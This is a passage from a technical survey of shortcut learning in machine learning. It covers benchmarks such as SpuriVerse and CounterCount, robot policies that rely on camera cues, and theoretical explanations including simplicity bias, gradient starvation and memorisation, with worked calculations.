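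Researchers invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes, including a birth city, a university and an employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the attribute linked to it, and otherwise the researchers chose that attribute at random. They trained small language models on biographies of half of these people, then tested the models with questions about people who were absent from the training data.

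When ρ was 0, some detection methods worked well because the model had no basis for an answer about an unfamiliar person and its uncertainty was detectable. When ρ was 0.9, most methods failed, including one that looked for signs of falsehood in the model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues also trained models to reply "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. As ρ rose, the models gave this reply less often and also recalled fewer facts about the people in their training data. Models with 1 billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

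The model's confidence can be justified. If 90% of people with a certain surname come from one city, a model should be about 90% confident that a stranger with that name does too. The mistake is presenting this guess as a fact about the person. A detector that measures only confidence cannot distinguish a guess based on the surname from knowledge of the person, just as a high score from the pneumonia network could come from the lungs or from the hospital's token.

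Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in larger models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, using short factual questions. They could not control the correlations in those models' training data, so they measured how often the people and things in a question appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the model's answer. When this overlap was higher, the models reported more confidence and repeated the same answer more consistently. In two smaller open models, most detectors did barely better than chance on the questions with the highest overlap.

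This measure is a rough substitute for ρ. Two names can appear together in many articles because they are closely connected, and then the association is often good evidence for the answer. The wrong answers in that group may also be near misses, such as a colleague of the right person, which would be hard to detect whatever their cause.

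## Large vision-language models

Large vision-language models learn from far more varied data than a bird classifier does, so their training images almost certainly include some cows on beaches. The models may still take shortcuts, because typical images can heavily outnumber these exceptions. In the CounterAnimal tests, CLIP models trained on 2 billion images still did worse when the background was unhelpful.

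Shortcuts are also harder to find in these models. Sagawa and colleagues could count the waterbirds on land in their training set, but outsiders can't do this for GPT-4o because OpenAI has not published its training data. These models also answer open-ended questions instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, so the shortcut may differ from one question to the next.

### From 11,225 errors to 124 cues

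In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started from a model's mistakes instead of a list of suspected cues. They tested GPT-4o on 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from four existing benchmarks, then looked for errors that a cue could explain.

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o answered wrongly | 11,225 |
| GPT-4o, shown the error, attributed it to a cue | 1,717 |
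| Human reviewers agreed | 194 |
| The cue lowered accuracy on new images | 124 |

For example, a model might classify the weather as rainy because someone in the picture is holding an umbrella, although the sun is visibly shining. To test such a cue, the researchers used GPT-4o to write two short descriptions of a sunny scene, one with an umbrella and one without, and an image generator to make ten pictures from each. They kept the question if at least one of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max) scored at least 30 percentage points lower on the pictures with the cue than on those without it.

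This is a good test because the question and the right answer stay the same whether or not the cue is present. But ten pictures of each kind is a small sample. A model with a true accuracy of 70% on both kinds would show a 30-point drop by chance about 11% of the time, and with three such models making independent errors, at least one would do so about 29% of the time. Since 64% of the questions passed, most of the cues are probably real, but some may be due to chance.

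The 124 questions are 1.1% of GPT-4o's errors. The true share due to shortcuts could be much higher, because the second stage relied on GPT-4o to identify its own shortcuts.

In 37% of the final set, the model apparently answered about the most eye-catching object in the picture instead of the one in the question. Another 33% involve objects that often appear together, as when a model says that a person walking with ski poles is skiing.

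### Scores below chance

The finished benchmark, SpuriVerse, contains the 124 original questions and the 1,240 synthetic pictures with the cue. Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on it, including these four:

| Model | Original questions | Synthetic pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
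| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original questions. GPT-4o did so because the researchers had first selected questions it got wrong, so it would have scored 0% if it had repeated its answers. The other models had no part in that first selection, but questions that one strong model gets wrong tend to be hard for others too. The low scores therefore show that the models share weaknesses, but an ordinary user would encounter these weaknesses far less often than the scores suggest.

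The synthetic pictures are a fairer test because nobody chose individual pictures that had produced wrong answers. Still, the set includes only cues that had misled one of three models.

The last column comes from 1,240 questions drawn at random from the same four benchmarks, not from the paired pictures without the cue. So o3's drop from 85.5% to 50.0% partly reflects different questions and the use of generated pictures instead of the originals. Comparing results within the pairs would isolate the cue's effect much better.

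### A warning, and training on the cues

Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score on the original questions from 16.1% to 25.0%. Asking it more specifically to describe any misleading features first, and then answer without relying on them, raised its score to 41.9% and lowered its score on ordinary questions by only about 2 points. With the same prompt, Llama 3.2 11B reached 50.0% and Qwen 2.5 7B reached 51.6%, both only slightly better than guessing.

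Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the two smaller models on 70% of the cues and tested them on about 25 held-out cues.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, unseen cues | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, unseen cues | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Synthetic pictures with a cue | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
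| Both | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on pictures with a cue roughly doubled accuracy on unseen cues, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 points for Qwen and nearly 17 for Llama. The researchers suggest that the models learned to ignore dominant cues in general, and that they had needed shortcuts to do well on ordinary questions.

The fine-tuned models could instead have learned to avoid the tempting answer, because it was wrong in every one of these training pictures. BERT similarly learned from lopsided examples that a hypothesis never follows from a passive premise. Avoiding the tempting answer would work on unseen cues but fail on ordinary questions, where that answer is usually right. Testing the fine-tuned models on the paired pictures without a cue would help to decide between the two explanations, since a model that had learned to use the whole scene should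 still do well on them.

### Counting legs from memory

The models in SpuriVerse are now several generations old. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on a simpler kind of question. They generated a picture of a familiar subject, such as a rabbit, then edited it to change the number of some part, giving the rabbit four ears, for example. The cue is the kind of animal, which normally indicates the number of ears, and the intended feature is the ears in the picture.

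The dataset has 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures. On average, the 16 models answered 91.6% of questions correctly for the normal pictures and 49.5% for the altered ones. Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures, at 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones.

When the models were wrong about an altered picture, they gave the usual number 77% of the time. Each question offered four choices, one of which was the usual number, so a model choosing wrong answers at random would have picked it only a third of the time. Poor counting alone would not produce this pattern. The models made similar mistakes when they had to supply the number themselves.

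The majority vote of 25 people per picture was right for 97.5% of the altered pictures. If each person had independently been right only 70% of the time, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. The comparison with the models therefore overstates how accurate individual people are, but this doesn't affect the finding about the models' wrong answers.

Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways to make the models count:

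| Change | Effect on accuracy for altered pictures |
|---|---|
| Calling a parrot "this animal" in the question | Almost none |
| Blurring everything except the parts to count | +4.3 points |
| Warning that some pictures have unrealistic counts | +4.3 points |
| Allowing the model to reason first (four open models) | +3.8 points |

The first two results suggest that the models recognise the animal in the picture, whatever the question calls it, and then recall the usual number. The researchers switched reasoning off for the main scores. GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5 might do better with it on, although the last result shows only a small gain in the open models.

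*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar drops on other altered pictures, including clothing logos and brain scans. GPT-5 fell from 78.3% to 46.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 70.7% to 46.6%. The test was deliberately hard, because the prompts drew attention to the usual answer before the question. Giving the models an enlarged view of the altered part helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but several open models gained little or got worse.

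### Rare animals and impossible ones

A five-headed giraffe is not a legitimate input for any ordinary product. It is useful for diagnosis, because a model that reports one head must have got the number from somewhere other than the picture, but nobody will lose much by the mistake. Other edits in CounterCount produce things that really exist:

| Altered picture | Is it a legitimate rare case? |
|---|---|
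| A hand with seven fingers | Yes, some people are born with extra fingers |
| A car with six wheels | Yes, a few such vehicles exist |
| A cottage with three chimneys | Yes, and it is hardly even rare |
| A spider with four legs | Yes, spiders can lose legs |
| A Starbucks logo with two crowns | Yes, for a tool that looks for counterfeits |
| A giraffe with five heads | No |
| Mount Fuji with four peaks | No |

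The models did worst when the edit removed something. They gave the usual number for 64–67% of pictures with a part missing, compared with 22–36% of those with a part added. Missing parts are much more common than extra ones in real life. A model that describes photographs for a blind user, or fills in a vet's records, should notice when a dog has only three legs.

However, "four" is often a sensible answer for a dog with three visible legs. When an ordinary photograph shows only three, the fourth is usually hidden behind another, and the question is how many legs the dog has, not how many are visible. Alzahrani and colleagues checked that their edits were clearly visible, but a model would still have learned in training to allow for hidden legs. This tendency, which is useful most of the time, may explain some of the difference between removed and added parts.

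Accuracy on altered pictures also varied by subject, from 20% for insects and other crawling creatures to 82% for housing. Real cottages have varying numbers of chimneys, while nearly all spiders have eight legs. The models seem to rely on the usual number most where it is most dependable, as a model trained to minimise its average loss would. The difficulty of counting larger numbers probably contributes too, because accuracy fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more.

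### Waterbirds without any training

Roder and Schweighofer gave the Waterbirds test images to three general-purpose models that had not been trained on the dataset. They told one, Qwen3-VL-Thinking, to ignore the background. The averages here count every test image equally.

| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.0% | 31.5% |
| SAM 3 | 64.1% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking, told to ignore the background | 86.5% | 70.6% |
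| ResNet-50, ordinary training on Waterbirds | 93.6% | 74.9% |
| ResNet-50, group DRO on Waterbirds | 94.8% | 82.2% |

Qwen did far better than CLIP, but it was still slightly worse on its weakest group than a small network with ordinary training. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Qwen, because the trained networks could learn the dataset's probable labelling errors from the training images, while Qwen was marked wrong when it recognised those birds correctly. But there are too few such errors to explain a worst-group error rate of nearly 30%.

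On the other hand, Qwen's score doesn't depend on whether a particular training set includes the rare combinations. When images of them were missing from the training set, even group DRO scored only 27.6% on its worst group. A developer with no such images might do better with a general model than with a specially trained one. It isn't clear how much the instruction helped, since the main comparison doesn't include Qwen without it.

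Backgrounds can also make these models report objects that are not there. *PURGE*, the method in *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), tests for this by erasing an object from a photograph and asking the model whether the object is present. If the erasure is clean, a "yes" can come only from the surroundings.

### What larger models get right

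In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. Examples include counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them and naming the colours of certain letters in a neon sign. The researchers started with questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries in May or June 2026, then wrote three close variants of each.

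*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% by this stricter measure.

Small random errors are enough to explain most of the drop to 85.8%, without any special difficulty with variants. If each of four independent answers has a 97% chance of being right, all four will be right only 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time. The exam results also don't show whether cues caused the mistakes. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text, but a model may miscount the mugs simply because its visual perception is poor.

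Some visual abilities have improved a lot. *FlowBench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra answered questions about distances and positions in real scenes more accurately than people in every category. It scored 94.2% on relations such as left and right, compared with 87.2% for people, though they answered different sets of questions. People still did better in simulated scenes. Counting improved much less in *HumanSightBench* (2026), where models scored between 4.6% and 27.5% on it even as their overall scores rose.

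The evidence on whether larger models rely less on shortcuts is mixed. In most model families in CounterCount, larger versions were more accurate on altered pictures and gave the usual number less often. But accuracy fell with size in the Gemma 3 family, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5 did worse than the best open models, which are presumably smaller. The best open model, Gemma 4 31B, got 64.6% of the altered pictures right, far below the scores on normal pictures.

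Larger models seem to have more unused ability. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, showed models 16 worked examples before each question, such as a five-legged dog with the answer "five". For the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, accuracy rose by 27.2 points on pictures that conflict with the usual answer and by 2.9 points on normal pictures. The 32B version gained 15.1 points on the conflicting pictures, and the 4B and 8B versions gained less.

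Examples in a single prompt can't teach a model to see, so the large models must already have been able to recognize much of the evidence they had not been using. The examples may also have made the models less likely to give the usual answer, since about half came from altered pictures. The largest model's accuracy on counting questions about normal pictures fell by 6.3 points, which is consistent with this effect.

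Scale therefore appears to help most with errors caused by poor recognition. Larger models are better able to set aside the usual answer when something prompts them to, but they still do not do so reliably on their own. Newer models also differ from older ones in their data and training methods, so size may not explain all of the improvement.

### Robots that follow the camera instead of the instruction

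A shortcut can make a robot take the wrong action. A robot policy is a model that turns camera images, and usually a written instruction, into movements. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot demonstrations from many separate projects. In a simulated scene, they told three of these policies to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently tried to pick up a can of Coke instead.

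The spoon task came from one project's data and the Coke task from another's. Each project had its own robot, room and camera positions, so a policy could often infer the project, and therefore the likely tasks, from the image without using the instruction. Xing and colleagues blame the limited variety within each project's demonstrations and the limited overlap between projects, which they call fragmentation.

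They express this with mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose a dataset consists of two equal parts with no camera positions or tasks in common, and that camera and task are independent within each part. Then

normalised mutual information = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety within the parts, measured in bits. If each part has one camera position and one task, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the camera reveals the task completely. If each part has four equally common camera positions and four equally common tasks, each of these contributes 2 bits, C is 8 and the result is 4/12 = 0.33.

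More variety does not remove the cue. In the second case, the camera still narrows eight possible tasks to four. To remove the cue, the parts must overlap and their proportions must match. A second formula in the paper gives an upper limit of zero on the mutual information whenever both parts contain all the same cameras and tasks. This can't be right in general. Suppose each part uses its own main camera 90% of the time and its own main task 90% of the time, and the other part's main camera or task otherwise. The first camera still accompanies the first task 82% of the time. The thousand photographs of cows and camels had the same problem.

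Xing and colleagues tested the idea in simulation. They built datasets from two parts, each with its own range of camera positions and its own object positions, then tested the policies with the pairings swapped. More variety within the parts and smaller differences between them generally reduced reliance on the camera. But when each task had its own camera position, raising the number of positions from 2 to 10 only created more cues, which made the problem worse and reduced one policy's success rate to zero.

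They also trained a real robot arm, using π₀, a policy that had already been trained on large robot datasets. In their demonstrations, one object always appeared with the first camera and another with the second. When the researchers swapped the cameras, the robot succeeded only 20% of the time and often did the task it had learned with that camera. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both camera positions. Success with the swapped cameras rose to 75%, and the robot stopped doing the wrong task, although the new data contained no examples of the first two objects with their cameras swapped.

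Generating artificial views of each scene from the other camera's position also raised success to 55%. A developer could use that method on existing data, but the researchers have not tried it on anything as large as Open X-Embodiment. They also have not established which cues the policies trained on the full collection rely on. The million demonstrations show that even a large dataset can leave a model with a shortcut if it is made of many narrow collections that barely overlap. In the arm experiment, a small amount of data connecting the two collections made a large difference.

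## Why training settles on the cue

Ordinary training often produces a model that relies on cues such as the ground behind a cow or the camera that films a robot, even though the formula for the average loss has no term for either. This happens for two separate reasons. In some tasks, the cue provides information that the intended feature lacks, so the rule with the lowest average loss has to use it. In others, the intended feature would be enough, but training still produces a model that relies on the cue.

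### When the cue improves the average

Suppose a label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The model receives two numbers, x and c. The intended feature x is y plus noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The cue c equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise, independently of the noise.

The most accurate rule adds up the evidence from both, measured as the logarithm of the odds that y is +1:

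- The evidence from x compares the heights of two bell curves, one centred on +1 and one on −1. The logarithm of their ratio is [(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²]/2 = 2x.
- The evidence from c is ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94, with the sign of c.

The rule therefore answers +1 when 2x + 2.94c is positive. When the label is +1 and the cue is right, the rule is correct if x is above −1.47. Since x is 1 plus noise, the noise has to be above −2.47, which happens 99.3% of the time. If the cue is wrong, x has to be above 1.47 and the noise above 0.47, which happens 31.8% of the time. The calculation for the other label works the same way. Average accuracy is 0.95 × 0.993 + 0.05 × 0.318 = 0.960. A rule that uses x alone is correct whenever the noise is above −1, which happens 84.1% of the time in every group.

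| Rule | Usual pairings | Rare combinations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x + 2.94c | 99.3% | 31.8% | 96.0% |
| Intended feature alone | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Cue alone | 100% | 0% | 95.0% |

No model can beat an average of 96.0% with these two inputs, so a bigger network would not help. More data of the same kind would only bring the learned weights closer to 2 and 2.94. A developer who wants 84% on the rare combinations has to accept a 12-point drop in the average.

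D'Amour and colleagues call shortcut learning a structural failure when a model that follows the intended rule cannot get the best held-out score. In their example, surgical ink beside a skin lesion can reflect information that the rest of the photograph lacks.

The size of the problem depends on how noisy the intended feature is. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the evidence from x becomes 8x. The best rule then gets 89.7% of the rare combinations right, while a rule that uses only the intended feature averages 97.7%. With a standard deviation of 0.25, both figures are above 99.9% and the cue hardly matters. Sharper images can therefore weaken this kind of shortcut even if the cue doesn't change.

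### Simplicity bias

A network can fail to use the intended feature even when that feature is reliable. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images made of two small pictures, one above the other. In one class, a handwritten 0 stood above a car, and in the other, a handwritten 1 stood above a truck. The researchers then replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a random image. Replacing the digits reduced the networks to guessing, but replacing the vehicles had no effect on their answers, even though a network trained on the vehicles alone got 95.4% right.

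This tendency is called simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary between the classes needs.

A network loses no accuracy by ignoring the vehicles when the digits always predict the label. A second experiment is more surprising because the simple feature was less reliable than the others. A single cut along the simple feature classified 95% of examples correctly. Each of several other features could classify every example correctly, but this took six cuts because the two classes alternated in seven bands. Networks trained only on the banded features reached 100% on the held-out test. When the researchers added the simple feature, the networks relied on it exclusively and scored about 95%.

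The worked example cannot explain this result, because the networks ended up with a worse average than they could have reached. Their training accuracy was 98–99.9%, so they must have memorised most of the examples that the simple feature misclassified. However, the data were artificial, and few real features alternate in seven bands.

### Gradient starvation

One explanation is that learning the cue removes most of the pressure to learn anything else. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) developed the theory.

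Training changes a network's weights in small steps, and each example pushes them in the direction that would reduce its own loss. Let m be the margin, which is how strongly the output favours the right answer. With the usual loss, ln(1 + e^−m), the size of the push is

push = 1 / (1 + e^m)

At the start, m is 0 and the push is 0.5. Once the cue has raised m to 5, the push is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. A clear photograph of a cow on grass could teach a network what cows look like, but it has almost no influence once the network can confidently label it from the grass.

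The main demonstration used points on a plane in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. At first no straight line could separate the crescents, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a vertical line could just fit between the classes. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, a different architecture and several standard ways of preventing overfitting did not change this result.

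*Gradient Starvation* compares shortcut learning to learning from a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. The book contains all the information needed to learn chess, but a network can get every position right by following the arrows, which leaves it no errors to learn from.

A better-known experiment in the same paper is less convincing. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The researchers coloured the digits so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one part of the training data, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test data. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 23.7% on the test, while one trained on grey digits scored 73.0%. But the researchers had deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a digit's shape agreed with its label only 75% of the time. Whenever shape and colour disagreed, colour was the better guess.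 The rule with the highest average accuracy on the training data would always follow colour and would score 10% on the test, so the statistics of the training data are enough to explain the failure.

The CelebA hair colour result is better evidence. A penalty on large outputs, which keeps the margins small, raised accuracy on blond men from 40.4% to 83.2%. The photographs must have contained information about hair that ordinary training had not used. However, the researchers tuned the penalty separately for each class, and that alone could have helped the rarer class.

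The theory in *Gradient Starvation* applies to extremely wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a similar result for a two-layer network without that simplification. In their task, the label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither predicts it alone. A third input, the cue, usually equals the label. The network learns the cue exponentially fast, and the large margins on the usual pairings then hold back learning of the other two inputs. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the usual pairings and 0% on the rare ones, even with enough data to learn the intended rule if the cue were absent.

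The proof requires the share of rare combinations to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. When the share stays fixed, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the intended rule while retaining the cue. Gradient starvation may then delay learning of the intended rule rather than permanently prevent it.

### Predictive features and available features

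In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They object that the "strength" of a feature in *Gradient Starvation* mixes the two.

To separate the effect of a feature's reliability from that of its availability, the researchers built inputs from two hidden numbers, the intended feature and the cue. The intended feature indicated the right label 90% of the time. The cue was less reliable, but they could multiply its scale to make it more available. They compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, and counted the network as biased only if it used the cue more than that classifier did. When they amplified the cue 64 times relative to the intended feature,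 networks relied on it too much even though it was right only 85% of the time. Deeper networks were more biased, and linear models showed little bias.

In a version with pictures, the colour of a circle and the colour of a square each indicated the label. A standard image network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was the less reliable cue. This may partly explain why backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the animal does, so often become shortcuts.

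Hermann and colleagues then used Waterbirds images. They kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on birds with the unusual background fell much faster than the best classifier's would have. Shrinking the background or removing its colour reduced the errors.

But the comparison assumes a classifier that identifies the bird almost perfectly. As with the polar bears on grass, the network may rely on the background partly because it recognizes the animal poorly. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that making a cue more predictive also raised its measured availability, so the two properties are hard to separate in practice.

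### Memorising the exceptions

A large network can correctly classify all 56 waterbirds on land in its training set and still fail on new ones. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied how this depends on model size in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They weighted the rare groups more heavily so that all four groups counted equally, which removes the statistical reason to use the cue.

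| Error on the worst group in new data | Best smaller model | Models that fit every training example |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | Over 60% for the larger ones |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

The larger models had better average accuracy on both tasks. When training gives extra weight to the exceptions, a small model that relies on the cue gets them wrong and cannot memorise them, so it has to use the intended feature. A large model can use the cue for the common groups and memorise the rest. In the linear models that Sagawa and colleagues analysed, the extra weight eventually has no effect once the model can fit every example.

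They suggest that training favours whichever solution requires less memorisation. In the worked example, a rule based on the cue has to memorise about 50 exceptions out of 1,000, while a rule based on the intended feature has to memorise about 159. If the noise is half as large, the intended feature leaves only about 23 exceptions, fewer than the cue. Consistent with this, larger models in their simulations did worse on rare groups only when those groups were small and the cue was informative enough compared with the intended feature.

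The theorem covers a more extreme case. If at most one example in 2,001 is a rare combination and the cue is very clean, a large enough linear model misclassifies at least two-thirds of the examples in some group.

This is consistent with the earlier result on Waterbirds, in which the standard network memorised the exceptions and still did better on new ones than two networks that had memorised less. All three had ordinary training, without extra weight on the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues found that under ordinary training, models of every size do badly on the worst group.

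### Geometric and statistical skew

Memorisation is a natural explanation when the intended feature is noisy, but networks also use cues when that feature is perfectly reliable and easy to learn. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) begins with the simplest such task, in which the intended feature always equals y and the cue usually does. The data therefore consist of four distinct points, one for each group. On such data, gradient descent (training in small steps that reduce the loss) eventually approaches the classifier with the widest gap between the classes. That classifier ignores the cue, however strongly the cue correlates with y.

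In real data, unlike the four points, some examples are harder to separate than others. Nagarajan and colleagues found that a linear classifier needs larger weights as the number of examples grows. It can use the intended feature for every example, which takes large weights, or use the cue for the usual pairings and add smaller weights to separate the few exceptions. The widest gap corresponds to the smallest total weights, so training settles on the second solution, an effect they call geometric skew.

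Let r be the size of the weights needed to separate the rare examples alone, divided by the size needed to separate all of them. If the cue is +1 or −1, then

1 − 2√r ≤ weight on the cue ≤ 1/r − 1

When r is 0.04, the weight on the cue is at least 0.6. This lower limit is not useful once r reaches 0.25. The upper limit falls to zero as r approaches 1.

The second problem, statistical skew, arises because training stops after a finite time. Suppose the cue is right 95% of the time in the four-point task. The first training step increases the weights on the intended feature and the cue in the ratio 1 to 0.90 (0.95 − 0.05). Later updates are smaller. With the exponential loss that Nagarajan and colleagues analyse, the weight on the cue levels off at ½ × ln 19 = 1.47, while the weight on the intended feature grows only as the logarithm of the training time. Halving the cue's relative weight therefore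 requires roughly squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

Such a model soon gets all four points right, but it can still fail on new data where the cue is stronger or the intended feature is weaker.

To isolate statistical skew in neural networks, researchers made two copies of every image, one with the cue matching the label and one with it reversed. They then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Exact copies do not change which boundaries separate the data, so they add no geometric skew. Networks trained on the duplicated data still relied more on the cue than networks trained without the duplicates.

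*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a similar condition for very wide networks. Early in training, the network learns the cue faster if

(strength of the cue) × (2α − 1) > strength of the intended feature

where α is the share of examples with the usual pairing. If α is 0.95, the cue has to be only 1.11 times as strong as the intended feature. If α is 0.6, it has to be five times as strong.

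### Equal scores, different models

If the explanations so far are right, repeating the training should produce roughly the same shortcut. But D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the ResNet-50 image network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, and found that some failures varied from run to run.

| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
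| Heavily pixelated images | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Images with altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied settings) | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

If the scores on pixelated images follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would typically be about 11 points apart. Scores on the ordinary held-out test were little help in predicting which copies did well on the altered images, so a developer could not have used them to pick the best copy. The seed mattered much less on ObjectNet than on pixelated images.

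The same thing happened with gender, which, unlike pixelation, is a cue that a model can use as a shortcut. The researchers trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to score how similar two sentences are. They then compared how similar each version rated a sentence about a doctor, for example, to the same sentence about a woman and to the same sentence about a man. Across the versions, the correlation between these differences in score and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, even though all the versions scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test.

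D'Amour and colleagues suggest that variation between runs distinguishes underspecification from structural failure. Large variation is good evidence that the training data do not determine which rule the model learns. A failure that appears in every run is harder to interpret, because simplicity bias can also produce it every time even when a better rule exists, as it did in Shah's experiments.

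### Where the explanations disagree

Researchers disagree about whether linear models are biased towards available features. Hermann and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a linear network has no such bias. But Holstege and colleagues trained a linear classifier on artificial data, and it relied more on a cue that was right only 90% of the time than on an almost perfectly reliable intended feature. The cue's scale was five times larger, so a fifth of the weight had the same effect. Because the penalty is proportional to the square of the weight, it was 25 times smaller for the cue.

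The difference probably comes from how much each model could memorise. Holstege and colleagues gave the classifier up to about 2,000 columns of noise and only 1,000 examples, so it could memorise the exceptions. Hermann and colleagues trained on 3,200 examples with 100 columns. The claim that linear models are unbiased seems safe only when they can't memorise the exceptions.

There is also disagreement about whether more data helps. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels:

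total length = length of the rule + N × (average bits needed per label, given the rule)

Suppose a rule based on the cue takes 100 bits to describe, and an error-free rule based on the intended feature takes 1,000. If the cue is right 95% of the time, correcting its mistakes takes about 0.286 bits per example. The intended rule becomes shorter than the cue rule plus its corrections after 900/0.286, or about 3,100, examples. If the cue is right 99% of the time, this happens after about 11,100 examples.

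This might explain why Shah's networks kept the less reliable feature. Without the simple feature, each label takes one bit to encode, so the banded features save one bit per example. With it, only the 10% of examples in its ambiguous zone still need that bit, so the banded features save an average of 0.1 bits per example. They would then need about ten times as much data to justify their extra complexity. Repeating the experiment with that much data would test this explanation.

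Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, trained models on smaller and smaller random subsets of Waterbirds. Average accuracy stayed high while worst-group accuracy fell, as the compression theory predicts. However, a random tenth of the training set contains only about six waterbirds on land, so almost any theory would predict the same result.

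Marty and colleagues also predict that too much data can do harm. They watermarked coloured digits with a different set of patterns for each data source. The patterns are hard to memorise, so with little data a learner does better to ignore them. With enough data, it can use them to identify the source, which improves its average performance. In their experiments, neural networks moved from one feature to another in the predicted order. The signatures of individual scanners in medical images could work the same way, so adding more scans from the same hospitals might strengthen a shortcut.

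### Which cause fits which case

| Case | Likely cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia and hospital tokens | Statistical | The networks found only limited evidence in the lungs, and the hospital changed the odds by a factor of 43 |
| Suggested diagnoses | Statistical | The suggestion was right more often than the model was on its own |
| COVID-19 detectors | Both | The source of the image was a perfect guide in the training data, and apparently easy to detect |
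| The tank story, if it were true | Optimisation or luck | Tanks and weather both matched the labels perfectly |
| BERT and word overlap | Mostly optimisation | The two sentences determine the answer, and adding counterexamples did not lower ordinary accuracy |
| Waterbirds | Both | The birds are usually identifiable, but a network that recognises them imperfectly gains from the background |

For BERT, luck matters as well, since its scores on some kinds of word overlap varied widely between runs.

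The cause determines what a developer has to give up to fix the problem. If the cue adds information about the usual cases, a model that ignores it will have a lower average score, as in the worked example. If the intended feature is good enough by itself, better training can improve accuracy on the rare groups without that loss. This improvement may still be hard to achieve. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), which proposes its own remedy, no general solution to simplicity bias was previously known.

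## Finding a shortcut before it fails

Before developers can fix a shortcut they have to find it, and how hard that is depends mostly on what they already suspect.

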